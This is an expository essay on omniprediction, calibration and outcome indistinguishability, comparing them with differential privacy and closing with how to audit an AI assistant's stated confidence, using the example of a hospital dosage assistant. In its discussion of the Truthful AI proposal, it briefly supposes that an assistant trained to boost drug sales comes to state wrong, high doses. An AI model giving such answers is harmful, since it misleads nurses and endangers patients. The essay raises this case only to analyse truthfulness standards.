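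The groups on which the predictor must be multiaccurate depend on the losses and the rivals. If every rival makes a yes-or-no decision, multiaccuracy on the sets where each rival decides "yes" is enough for every bounded loss. If the rivals output a number t and the loss has the form g(t) − yt, as in linear and logistic regression, multiaccuracy for the rivals themselves is enough, because the second factor in the formula above is then −t for any g. For arbitrary losses and rivals with many possible outputs, the predictor must be multiaccurate for every function of a rival's output, and that class can be much harder to learn.

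Multicalibration does not need the larger class when the losses are convex. A loss is convex if the loss from an average of several decisions is never more than the average of their losses. Among cases with the same forecast, multicalibration makes the rival's decisions nearly uncorrelated with the outcomes, so by convexity, replacing those decisions with their average does not noticeably raise the loss. The rival can then do little better than a single fixed decision, and k(v) is the best fixed decision. This argument fails without convexity, and *Omnipredictors* shows that multicalibration may then not be enough.

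Calibrated multiaccuracy takes less computation to achieve than multicalibration. The algorithm alternates between correcting a group and recalibrating all the scores, and both steps bring the predictions closer to p*. In the best bounds known in 2022, it calls a weak learner about 1/σ² times, where σ is the correlation that the learner's rules are guaranteed to have with the errors. Multicalibration with tolerance α takes about 1/(α²σ⁴) calls. If both parameters are 0.1 and constants are ignored, calibrated multiaccuracy takes 100 calls and multicalibration takes a million. In preliminary experiments with several common losses, the resulting predictor was always competitive with the best linear model trained for each loss, and sometimes did better.

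### How much calibration a decision needs

Ana's first inequality requires only that forecasts are right on average over the range from 0 to 20%, not at each separate value. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees that perfect calibration gives every user. The first, "no surprises", is that the average loss is what the forecasts led the user to expect. The second, "no regrets", is the property in Foster and Vohra's theorem, that no relabelling of the forecasts would reduce the loss. The first guarantee is decision OI, and it holds approximately if forecasts are right on average over every range. An auditor can check that condition with a modest sample.

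The second guarantee is harder to check. Hu and Wu proposed measuring violations by the calibration decision loss, which is the largest reduction in loss that any user with a bounded proper loss could get by relabelling the forecasts. No finite sample is enough to estimate this quantity when forecasts can take infinitely many values, because each forecast may occur only once, and a relabelling could then fit any outcomes.

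*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* proves that the quantity remains impossible to estimate even if only smooth relabellings are considered, because a smooth curve can cross a user's cutoff any number of times in tiny wiggles. The estimate is feasible for relabellings that never reverse the order of two forecasts, since these cross each cutoff only once. Isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method, fits such a relabelling by pooling neighbouring scores whose observed frequencies are in the wrong order. The paper proves that the result is an omnipredictor, competing with the best order-preserving relabelling for every proper loss at once. These relabellings use only the original forecast, however, so a constant forecast of 30% would meet this standard even if every cloudy morning led to rain.

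### How much data it takes

Serving many users takes little more data than serving one. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) showed that about d/ε² cases are enough, where d measures the flexibility of the rivals. Up to logarithmic factors, this is also the best possible rate for a single loss. Their predictors were randomised. Gibbs and Tibshirani achieved the same rate without randomness for proper losses, and Noarov and Roth did so for much more general losses, using the same method they used for multicalibration. Multicalibration itself needs about 1/ε³ cases.

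Gibbs and Tibshirani also proved that calibrated multiaccuracy needs at least about 1/ε^2.5 cases, which falls between the two rates. Calibration is easier to verify with a few distinct scores, each used often, whereas multiaccuracy may require many scores to follow the features. But Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, note that this result relies on adding up the gaps at each score. If calibration only has to hold over ranges of scores, which is all that decisions require, the extra cases are not needed.

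These rates assume independent cases. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) shows that if an adversary picks the cases one at a time, no forecaster can do about as well as its rivals under every bounded proper loss, even when there are only two rivals. In the proof, a fair coin decides each day's weather, and the adversary uses the earlier flips to choose the next case so that, in hindsight, some cutoff perfectly separates a rival's forecasts on wet days from those on dry days. A user with that cutoff would have had zero loss by following the rival. The forecaster cannot know the cutoff in advance, and does worse than the rival by at least 1/12 per day on average.

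The difficulty comes from users whose decisions flip at an arbitrary cutoff. For a family of losses that includes squared error and log loss, Liu and colleagues give a forecaster whose total excess loss over T days grows like T^(1/3), and they prove this rate is the best possible. Earlier work showed that all bounded proper losses can be handled if the rivals' forecasts are restricted to a fixed finite list of values.

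### Many outcomes and many groups

With more than two possible outcomes, the number of cases needed rises quickly. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs about 1/ε^(k+1) cases for k classes. At ε = 0.1, this is about 10,000 cases for three classes and 10^11 for ten. The algorithm achieves calibration and multiaccuracy together, and an earlier lower bound implies that exponential growth in k is unavoidable for this approach.

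For numerical outcomes, Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by forecasting a list of quantiles instead of a full distribution. Suppose a hospital can pay C to expand, but loses L if it does not expand and admissions exceed its capacity. It should expand when the forecast for the quantile at level 1 − C/L is above its capacity. If C/L is 0.2, this quantile is the number that admissions have an 80% chance of not exceeding. Every sufficiently regular proper loss for quantiles is a weighted mixture of the losses from such decisions, so forecasts that work well for all of these decisions also work well for every such loss. The average excess loss over T forecasts shrinks like 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. The method assumes that outcomes and forecasts lie on a fixed grid, so the result of Liu and colleagues does not apply. Kim and colleagues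 used the method to combine expert forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations.

Users may also care about different groups of people. An intensive-care doctor who must act quickly may want the fewest wrong yes-or-no decisions among patients with one condition, while an actuary wants a low squared error for one age group. In *Panprediction*, Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025) require a single predictor to do nearly as well as the best rival for every loss within every group. The tolerance for a group with a share P of the cases is ε/√P. To be within 0.05 of the best rival in a group with 1% of the cases, ε must be 0.005. The number of cases needed, about 1/ε², is then 40,000, of which about 400 come from the group. Multicalibration to within 0.05 in the same group took about 800,000 cases.

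Balakrishnan and colleagues reached the 1/ε² rate only with randomised predictors and needed 1/ε³ without randomness. Noarov and Roth have since reached 1/ε² with deterministic predictors too. The rate again grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

### An omnipredictor can be wrong on average

Until recently, most constructions of omnipredictors also achieved some form of calibration or multiaccuracy. Casacuberta and colleagues proved in October 2026 that omniprediction requires neither, and that an omnipredictor's average forecast can be far from the overall frequency of the outcome.

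In their example, translated here into weather, each day comes with a row of coin flips, and it rains if the number of heads is odd. Each rival can look at only one flip, which carries no information about the weather, so a constant forecast of 50% is an omnipredictor. A second predictor forecasts 100% on the wet days and 50% on the dry ones. Its average forecast is 75%, but it rains on only half of the days. It is still an omnipredictor, because moving a forecast towards the truth cannot make a user's decision worse. The decision changes only if the forecast crosses the user's cutoff, and the truth is then on the same side of the cutoff as the new forecast.

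The errors can also make losses look smaller than they are. Suppose the forecast is 50% on wet days and 0% on dry ones, so the average is 25%. Someone who loses 1.25 by getting wet has a cutoff of 80% and never takes an umbrella. The forecasts imply an average loss of about 0.31 per day for this person, but the actual loss is twice that. The omniprediction guarantee still holds, because no rival would have done better. An insurer who used these forecasts to budget for rain claims would set aside half of what was needed.

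Loss OI rules this out under mild conditions. Carrying an umbrella costs the same in any weather, which makes it what Casacuberta and colleagues call a neutral action. The rule "always carry an umbrella" therefore has the same loss on real and simulated outcomes. If that rule is one of the rivals, loss OI against it requires the user's own real and simulated losses to agree, which is decision OI. Comparing the user with each of the other rivals then gives hypothesis OI, with twice the tolerance. Loss OI is thus equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy, and it is the better standard for anyone who wants forecasts to be truthful as well as useful.

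Loss OI may be stronger than usefulness alone requires. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that algorithms aiming for it may sacrifice efficiency, because omnipredictors are more plentiful than predictors that satisfy loss OI. Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, give an example in which the rivals act on a weighted sum of the features, with a limit on the size of the weights. For yes-or-no outcomes and a broad family of losses, they prove that some predictor does at least as well as every such rival while using just one weighted sum, which a non-decreasing curve turns into a probability. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues had shown that predictors of this form cannot in general achieve calibrated multiaccuracy. An earlier construction had combined about 1/ε² such predictors.

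With K classes and d features, the worst case requires as many weighted sums as the smaller of d and K − 1. These results mainly concern which predictors exist. Bateni and colleagues give learning algorithms with bounds on the data required, but none that is efficient in general.

### As good as the rivals

An omnipredictor's users do about as well as they would with the best rival rule, but even that rule may do poorly. In the coin-flip example, Ana carries her umbrella every day under the constant 50% forecast and loses 1 per day. Someone who counted the heads would carry one only on wet days and lose an average of 0.5 per day. The guarantee still holds because none of the rival rules can be based on that count. A developer who advertises an omnipredictor should therefore say which rules it competes with, since a constant forecast at the right frequency is enough if those rules make the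 same decision every day.

The definition also assumes that a user's loss depends only on the decision and the outcome being predicted. Suppose Ana walks to work on half of her days and drives on the rest, when rain doesn't affect her. Her loss then also depends on how she travels, which the forecast doesn't take into account. Over 100 days with a forecast of 30%, it rains on 5 of the 50 walking days and 25 of the 50 driving days, so the forecast is calibrated. She follows it and carries an umbrella on all 50 walking days, for a loss of 1 each day and 50 in total. If she had left it at home, her loss would have been 5 on each of the 5 rainy walking days, or 25 in total.

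A panpredictor would protect Ana if its groups included "days when Ana walks" and its rivals included "never carry an umbrella". Groups do not help when decisions about different cases depend on each other. A hospital with ten free beds cannot decide about each patient separately, because admitting one may mean turning away another. The guarantee also assumes that forecasts do not change the outcomes.

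## Post-processing and composition compared with differential privacy

An omnipredictor's guarantee applies to people who act on its forecasts without changing them. But people also round and adjust forecasts, or combine several by averaging or multiplying them, and the guarantee may not cover the result. A similar problem arises in differential privacy, because analysts constantly process and combine the outputs of private algorithms. Differential privacy's success depends on two properties, closure under post-processing and composition, and outcome indistinguishability (OI) has each of them only in part.

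### What differential privacy guarantees

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a simple attack on a medical database that answers only questions about large groups. The attacker asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. The difference between the two answers reveals whether X has the trait.

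Differentially private algorithms prevent this by adding randomness. An early method comes from surveys about embarrassing behaviour. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" then says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" does so with probability 1/4. A single "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the person's true answer is "yes". With 1,000 people, the researcher can still get a good estimate of the true number by subtracting the 250 "yes" answers expected from the second flips and doubling the remainder.

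An algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's data and every set C of possible outputs,

Pr[A(x) is in C] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) is in C]

With ε = 0.01, changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by about 1%. In the survey, the largest ratio is 3/4 to 1/4, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Dwork (2022) stresses in *Differential privacy* that this is a worst-case definition. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's coin flips, and the inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, however unusual.

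Differential privacy doesn't prevent people from learning general facts. A study may show that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer may then charge a smoker more. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a breach of privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data.

### The two properties that made it usable

The first property is that any function of a private output is also private, with the same ε. If g is applied to the output, the result is in a set C exactly when the original output is in the set of values that g maps into C. The inequality in the definition holds for every set of outputs, including this one, so it also holds for the result. Dwork calls differential privacy "future-proof" because neither later computation nor outside information can increase the privacy loss. Weaker methods are vulnerable to outside information. When Netflix published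 viewing records without names for a competition, researchers identified some subscribers by matching the records with the Internet Movie Database.

The second property is composition. If an analyst runs an ε₁-private algorithm and an ε₂-private algorithm on the same data and publishes both outputs, the combination is (ε₁ + ε₂)-private. The two algorithms use independent randomness, so the probability of a pair of outputs is a product of two probabilities. Changing one person's data multiplies the first by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it multiplies their product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). This holds even if the analyst chooses the second algorithm after seeing the first output.

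Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows that this sum is sometimes the exact loss, but that the outputs responsible for it are very rare. In Steinke's example, an analyst publishes k counts with random noise added to each, and the full loss occurs only if all k noise terms are positive, which has probability 1/2^k. It therefore helps to tolerate a small probability of failure δ. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-private if the inequality above holds after adding δ to the right-hand side. The advanced composition theorem then states that k algorithms, each ε-private, are together (ε′, δ)-private with

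ε′ = kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

For small ε, this grows roughly like √k, because the losses from different outputs can be positive or negative and partly cancel. With ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, the two theorems give these totals:

| Number of analyses | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.8 |

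Basic composition gives a better bound than advanced composition for a few analyses, but a much worse one for many. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the exact privacy loss when all the algorithms have the same parameters. Dwork notes that when the parameters differ, computing the best bound is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem, but the simple formulas remain valid.

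These rules let engineers build large private systems from small private parts and divide a privacy budget among them. Organisations that hold data on the same people don't need to coordinate, because their privacy losses add up in a known way. The US Census Bureau used a variant of differential privacy for the 2020 census.

### Processing a forecast

A test for OI takes as input a case, an outcome and perhaps a forecast. Let T be any transformation of these inputs, and let B be a test that takes only T's output. Running T and then B is itself a test on the original data, with the same advantage as B. If this combined test belongs to the original class, B's advantage is at most ε. Otherwise the guarantee does not cover B. For example, if the class contains every test with up to 1,000 logic gates and T uses 300, the guarantee holds for every B with up to 700.

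The same reasoning proves that differential privacy survives processing. Privacy covers every set of outputs, so the combined test always stays in the class, whereas with OI it can fall outside. A forecast of 50% for everyone passed every efficient test on patients whose fates were certain but infeasible to predict. If each of those patients' files contains the fate in encrypted form and T decrypts it, a trivial B can compare the decrypted fate with the outcome. The two always match for real outcomes and match half of the time for simulated ones, so B has an advantage of 1/2. Leaking the key would make T easy to run, so outside information can break OI, although it cannot weaken differential privacy.

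Computing decisions from a forecast is a safe kind of processing. Suppose T replaces each forecast of rain with Ana's decision about her umbrella. The simulated weather still comes from the original forecast, so a test on her decision is equivalent to a test on the forecast that applies her 20% cutoff. If the class contains that test, her real losses match the losses she expected, which is the first step in the proof that omnipredictors work.

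A definition can also make more kinds of processing safe. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) requires the joint distribution of group membership, outcome and forecast to be nearly the same for real and simulated outcomes. No test that sees only these three things can then have an advantage above ε, even with unlimited computing power, so every transformation of them is safe. The guarantee still does not cover transformations that use other details of the case, such as an encrypted record.

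Applying a function to a forecast can break outcome indistinguishability if people still treat the result as a probability. Suppose it rains on half of the days with a 50% forecast, and someone squares every forecast. The new forecast for those days is 25%, so weather simulated from it is wet on a quarter of them, while real weather is wet on half. Among those days, the test "it rained" now has an advantage of 1/4. Squaring loses no information, since anyone who knows about it can take square roots, but the new numbers no longer match how often it rains. Differential privacy is preserved under such changes because it only limits what an output reveals about a person, and applying a function to the output cannot add information about them.

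Changing the forecasts raises a test's advantage by at most the average distance between the old and new forecasts, provided that the test could also compute the new forecasts from the old. For example, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.1 moves each forecast by at most 0.05, so it raises the advantage by at most 0.05. Dwork, Lin and colleagues bound the effect of rounding in this way. Showing the test a rounded forecast doesn't raise its advantage, because the rounded forecast is a function of the original, and drawing outcomes from the rounded forecast raises it by at most the rounding error.

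### Testing many cases at once

So far each test has seen a single case, but an auditor usually has a batch. Dwork and colleagues show that if no single-case test has an advantage above ε, then no test of the same size that sees k independent cases has an advantage above kε. The proof is what cryptographers call a hybrid argument, which replaces the real outcomes with simulated ones one at a time. For three cases it uses four batches:

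1. real, real, real
2. real, real, simulated
3. real, simulated, simulated
4. simulated, simulated, simulated

Suppose a test outputs 1 on the first batch with probability 0.8 and on the last with probability 0.5. The difference of 0.3 is the sum of the differences over the three steps, so the average step contributes 0.1. Because each step changes only one outcome, the batch test can be turned into a single-case test. The single-case test picks one of the three steps at random and puts the case being tested in the position that changes. It fills the other two positions with real or simulated outcomes, as that step requires, and runs the batch test. Its advantage is 0.1, a third of the batch test's, so if no single-case test has an advantage above ε, the batch test's advantage is at most 3ε.

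For this argument to hold, the cases must be independent draws from one population, which rules out consecutive days of weather. The single-case test also needs material to fill the other positions, so Dwork and colleagues give it past cases and let it query the predictor. Tests that cannot make queries can have suitable filler built in, but only if the class contains the resulting tests, and a class of 20 listed groups does not.

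The bound of kε can be nearly exact. If a predictor assigns probability 0 to an event that happens in 1% of cases, a test on one case has an advantage of at most 0.01. A test that checks whether the event happens at least once has an advantage of 0.096 with ten cases and 0.63 with 100. For other errors, the advantage grows more slowly. If the forecast is always 50% and the true frequency is 51%, the best test has an advantage of about 0.08 with 100 cases and 0.68 with 10,000, which is closer to the √k growth of advanced composition.

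The two examples differ because the ε in OI limits the difference between two probabilities, while the ε in differential privacy limits their ratio. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) treats a limit on the difference as differential privacy with ε = 0 and only a δ. The tolerance in OI therefore corresponds to δ, and the δs of separate algorithms add up. A small δ can still allow a severe failure. In Dwork's example, an algorithm that publishes the entire dataset with probability one in a million, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million. Similarly, a predictor that is completely wrong about 1% of patients and exactly right about the others satisfies OI with a tolerance of 0.01 against every test.

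An auditor with much more data than the developer should expect to find some fault. A developer who estimates a frequency near 50% from 10,000 cases will typically be off by about half a percentage point. An auditor with a million cases can measure the frequency about ten times as precisely and will usually detect the error.

OI composes more easily than differential privacy in one respect. Each private analysis uses up part of a limited privacy budget, but an OI predictor passes every test in the class at once, so adding a user with another test from the class doesn't weaken the guarantee for the others. Problems arise only when someone combines two tests into one outside the class. Suppose a language model always correctly answers French questions about capitals and English questions about citations, and always gets the other two combinations wrong. If all four are equally common, a score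 of 0.5 for every answer is correct on average for French questions and for questions about capitals, but far too low for French questions about capitals.

### Averaging two calibrated forecasters

Combining predictors causes more trouble than processing the output of one. Suppose someone flips two fair coins, and an event then happens with probability 0.9 if both land heads, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. Two forecasters each see a different coin. A forecaster who sees heads knows that the other coin is equally likely to show either side, and so gives a probability of 0.7, halfway between 0.9 and 0.5. A forecaster who sees tails gives 0.3. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average is not:

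| Coins | Share of cases | First forecast | Second forecast | Average | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The average of the two forecasts is 0.7 in cases where the event happens 90% of the time. Two forecasters who agree on 0.7 for different reasons have more evidence together than either has alone, and the average does not reflect this.

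Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that no weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is calibrated, unless one forecast gets all the weight. If a forecast p is calibrated, the average of p × y equals the average of p², where y is the outcome. Let q be the average of two calibrated forecasts p₁ and p₂. The average of q × y is then the average of (p₁² + p₂²)/2, which must equal the average of q² if q is calibrated. But the average of two squares is larger than the square of their average whenever the two numbers differ, so q can be calibrated only if the forecasts always agree. In the coin example, the average of q × y is 0.29 and the average of q² is 0.27.

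*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera with a similar result from 1995, and Hora with a 2004 version for numerical outcomes. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) reports that the average of two calibrated predictive distributions is too spread out, and that economists still use averaging widely.

Averaging forecasts often improves accuracy. In the coin example, each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.21, and their average has a score of 0.19. Averaging also preserves multiaccuracy. The advantage of a test that does not see the forecast depends only on the predictor's average error over certain cases. The error of an averaged forecast is the average of the two errors, so if both forecasters pass such a test, their average does too. Averaging can fail to preserve the guarantee at the next level, where tests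 see the forecast.

The remedy is to check the combined forecast against outcomes and correct it. Ranjan and Gneiting pass the average through a curve fitted to past data. In the coin example, the right curve moves 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.1 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. This lowers the Brier score to 0.17, the best possible without foreseeing the event itself. If the forecasts must also be right within groups, the developer can run the patching algorithm on the combined forecast. Either correction needs cases for which both forecasts and the outcome are known. Learning from the individual forecasts rather than just their average could extract more information, but five forecasters with ten levels each already produce 100,000 possible combinations.

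Averaging two private outputs requires no such correction. By composition, the pair has a privacy loss of at most 2ε, and so does the average, because it is a function of the pair.

### Multiplying forecasts

Suppose two basements in the same building flood on half of all rainy days, always together. A forecaster gives each a 50% chance of flooding on a rainy day. These forecasts are exactly right, and no test that uses only one basement's outcomes can refute them. Multiplying the forecasts gives a 25% chance that both flood, but the true chance is 50%. The test "both basements flooded" outputs 1 on half of the real rainy days and on a quarter of those simulated with independent floods, so it distinguishes real from simulated outcomes with advantage 1/4.

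Even Nature's own probabilities for each event would not determine the chance of both, because they do not show how often the events happen together. The basements could each flood half of the time but never on the same day, and the chance of both flooding would then be 0. The range of possible values gets wider in longer chains. If an argument has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, multiplication gives a 35% chance that all ten are right. The true chance can be anything from 0, if exactly one step is wrong every time, to 90%, if all ten are always right or wrong together.

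However the errors are related, the expected number of correct steps is nine, and the chance that at least one step is wrong is at most the sum of the steps' separate chances of error. This bound is useful when those chances are small. For ten steps that are each 99.9% reliable, it guarantees at least a 99% chance that all are right.

Forecasting a conjunction requires treating it as an outcome and testing it directly. If only a few conjunctions matter, each can be a yes-or-no event with its own predictor, which adds little work. But 20 events have about a million conjunctions, and separate predictors may contradict one another, for example by giving "both basements flood" a higher probability than "the first basement floods".

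Forecasting the joint outcome prevents such contradictions but requires much more data, because the number of joint outcomes doubles with each yes-or-no event. Two events have four joint outcomes, three have eight and ten have 1,024. For multicalibration with ℓ possible outcomes, Dwork, Lin and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about log(number of groups) + (1/ε)^ℓ cases, ignoring smaller factors. At ε = 0.1, the second term is 10,000 for two events and 100 million for three. A less demanding compromise is to test only some features of the joint outcome, as Farina and Perdomo did with pairs of states in their rainfall example.

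### Where the difference comes from

Differential privacy compares the output distributions of the same algorithm run on two datasets. The designer controls the algorithm, and so can prove that the two distributions are close without looking at any data. The designer can also use independent randomness for each algorithm, which allows the proof of composition to multiply probabilities. Outcome indistinguishability (OI) compares a predictor with Nature. The designer doesn't control how Nature generates outcomes, and the outcomes for two basements may not be independent.

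Differential privacy is a property of an algorithm and holds for every dataset. In nearly all the methods Dwork and Roth describe, it also holds against observers with unlimited computing power. A predictor satisfies OI only relative to a particular population and class of tests, so the same risk score can satisfy it at one hospital and fail it at another where patients differ.

OI cannot simply be strengthened until it matches differential privacy. A predictor that passed every possible test would have to be close to Nature's probabilities. No predictor can pass for every possible Nature, even if the only test is whether the event happened. If the event always happens, the test's advantage is 1 minus the average forecast, and if it never happens, the advantage is the average forecast. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

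The patching algorithm and the online forecasters come closer to a worst-case guarantee, but only because they see outcomes and correct their errors. The predictors that people average and multiply are finished and no longer do this, so each new combination has to be checked against the data.

### Using privacy to reuse data

Differential privacy is also directly useful for learning multicalibrated predictors. The patching algorithm chooses each check based on earlier ones, so it starts to fit noise if it keeps reusing the same sample. Drawing new cases for every check avoids this but takes a lot of data.

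Hébert-Johnson and colleagues addressed the problem in their original work on multicalibration by giving the algorithm access to the sample only through differentially private answers, such as frequencies with a little noise added. Suppose the whole procedure is differentially private with ε = 0.05 and ends by selecting a group. Replacing any one case in the sample with a fresh case from the population changes the probability of each selection by a factor of at most e^0.05, or about 5%. The selected group therefore cannot, on average, fit the cases in the sample much better than it fits fresh ones, so a bias found in the sample is likely to exist in the population too.

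This requires both properties of privacy. The learner computes every patch from the private answers, so by post-processing the patches are private too. Composition determines how much noise the answers need. The total privacy loss grows roughly like √k, so k checks need about √k times as much data as one check. For 10,000 checks, that is a factor of about 100 instead of 10,000.

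## Reading an AI system's statements as predictions

Everyone can recognise events such as rain and survival, but someone has to decide which event an AI system's text predicts. Usually, the event is that the answer is correct. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) treats a question together with its answer as the case, and the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is a hallucination.

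Suppose a hospital has an assistant that answers nurses' questions about drug doses. A nurse describes a patient, and the assistant replies, "The starting dose is 250 mg twice a day. Confidence: 90%."

### Five choices and a formula

Before testing such replies, an auditor has to settle five things:

1. **The population of questions.** Here it is the questions that nurses at this hospital ask. The auditor has a sample of 1,000, of which 800 concern adults and 200 concern children.
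2. **A rule that turns each reply into a claim.** The claim is the dose and how often to give it. The auditor ignores everything else in the reply.
3. **A record of whether the claim was true.** A pharmacist looks up each dose in a reference book and marks the reply correct if it is within 10% and the schedule matches.
4. **A stated probability.** This is the percentage in the reply.
5. **A class of tests and a tolerance.** The tests are simple programs that see the question, the reply, the percentage and the mark. The tolerance ε is 0.05.

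Let q be the question, r the reply and p the stated probability. Let y be 1 if the pharmacist marks the claim correct and 0 otherwise, and let ỹ be a simulated mark that is 1 with probability p. The assistant satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) if, for every test A in the class,

|Pr[A(q, r, p, y) = 1] − Pr[A(q, r, p, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε

On questions like these, no allowed test can distinguish by more than ε between the pharmacist's marks and random marks drawn with the assistant's stated probabilities. Each case has to include the reply because an assistant may answer the same question differently each time.

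Suppose the assistant states 90% every time and the pharmacist marks 900 of the 1,000 replies correct. The assistant is calibrated, but it got 780 of the 800 adult doses right and only 120 of the 200 children's doses. The test "the patient is a child and the dose is wrong" outputs 1 on 8% of the real records and 2% of the simulated ones. Its advantage is 0.06, so the assistant fails. The assistant would pass this test if it stated 97.5% for adults and 60% for children.

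These tests need only a log of past replies, which is the sample-access level that Dwork and colleagues defined. An auditor who can query the assistant could also repeat a question with the patient's weight converted from kilograms to pounds. If the dose changes, at least one of the two replies is wrong, and the auditor can check whether the stated confidence was low enough to allow for that error.

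### Which choices are judgements

Some of these matters are technical, such as how many replies the auditor needs or how to search for a group that fails, but deciding what counts as correct requires judgement. Detommaso and colleagues deliberately take no position on that decision and assume that someone has already labelled a modest number of answers by some criterion.

Whether a stated confidence is calibrated can depend on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose that 840 of the 900 correct doses match the reference book exactly and the other 60 are slightly off. A stated confidence of 90% is then calibrated under the pharmacist's 10% rule, but 6 points too high if only exact matches count. The better rule depends on how much a small error matters for the patient, which no statistical test can determine.

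The rule for extracting claims matters just as much, because a model can be calibrated under one rule and not under another. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call this rule a collapsing function, since it collapses "Paris" and "It's Paris" into one answer. They sample a model's answer to a question many times and take the share of the most common answer as its confidence. Suppose the dosage assistant answers a question ten times, with "250 mg twice a day" five times, "500 mg once a day" three times and "300 mg twice a day" twice. Its confidence is 50% if the rule keeps the whole schedule, but 80% if it keeps only the daily total, because the first two schedules both total 500 mg.

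Many systems use "probably" or "very likely" instead of a percentage. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to turn 11 such expressions into numbers. The models ranked the expressions as people do, but put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people. Some people place "possible" near zero and others near 50%.

One can count how often a phrase accompanies a right answer instead of asking what the phrase means. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, using science questions and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. People read "very likely" as 85%, but the number that best fitted the model's record was 36%. That figure may rest on few answers, since two other phrases received the same value and "likely" received 0.

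A number fitted to the assistant's record is useful to a program that processes its replies, but is a poor standard for judging the assistant. If the doses it calls "very likely" correct are right 36% of the time and the auditor defines "very likely" as 36%, the assistant passes automatically, while a nurse who reads the phrase as 85% is badly misled. A guarantee meant to protect readers has to use the probability they take the phrase to mean.

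However, readers interpret a phrase such as "likely" differently, so *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) represents each phrase as a distribution over probabilities. Even so, a phrase can be accurate on average across readers but inaccurate for each of them. If half of the nurses read "likely" as 60% and half as 80%, and doses described as "likely" to be right are right 70% of the time, every nurse is off by 10 percentage points.

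*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as calibrated for a given reader if the reader's forecasts after reading it are calibrated. For example, a doctor might read a clinical note written by a language model and then forecast the diagnosis. The definition doesn't rely on a fixed dictionary of phrases and applies even to a long note with several hedged claims, but the guarantee covers only readers who interpret the text as the given reader does.

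### The standard proposed in *Truthful AI*

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) examines what rules should govern statements by AI systems. It recommends starting with a standard of truthfulness instead of honesty, partly because judging truthfulness does not require an account of what an AI system believes.

Their other reason is that an honesty rule leaves a loophole. If false statements are profitable, developers may end up with systems that believe them. Suppose a drug company trains the dosage assistant to increase sales, and the assistant comes to believe that high doses are correct. The assistant would pass an honesty check, but the pharmacist would still mark its doses wrong. Evans and colleagues also rejected a standard based on harm, because tracing the consequences of a statement is difficult and expensive.

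Because no system is always right, "Truthful AI" proposes banning "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. A class of tests is one way to make "should have been able to recognise" precise. A very simple test shows that 90% is too high for children's doses, so an assistant that keeps stating it could reasonably be called negligent.

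But a ban on negligent falsehoods applies to each statement an assistant makes, and OI is a property only of its whole record. If the assistant suggests a dose for a child with 60% confidence and the dose is wrong, the error is consistent with OI, because 40 of every 100 such replies are expected to be wrong. A regulator might reasonably hold that an assistant should not suggest a dose that has a 40% chance of being wrong, but that rule requires a separate threshold, which OI does not supply.

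Evans and colleagues suggest adjudication bodies, which would rule on challenged statements, and certification bodies, which would assess whether whole systems are reliably truthful. An OI audit is a form of certification, but it needs something like an adjudicator to judge whether individual statements are true.

Whoever supplies the marks has a lot of power, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture such bodies. They suggest having several evaluators, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets. One reader objected that Wikipedia faces many complaints of political bias.

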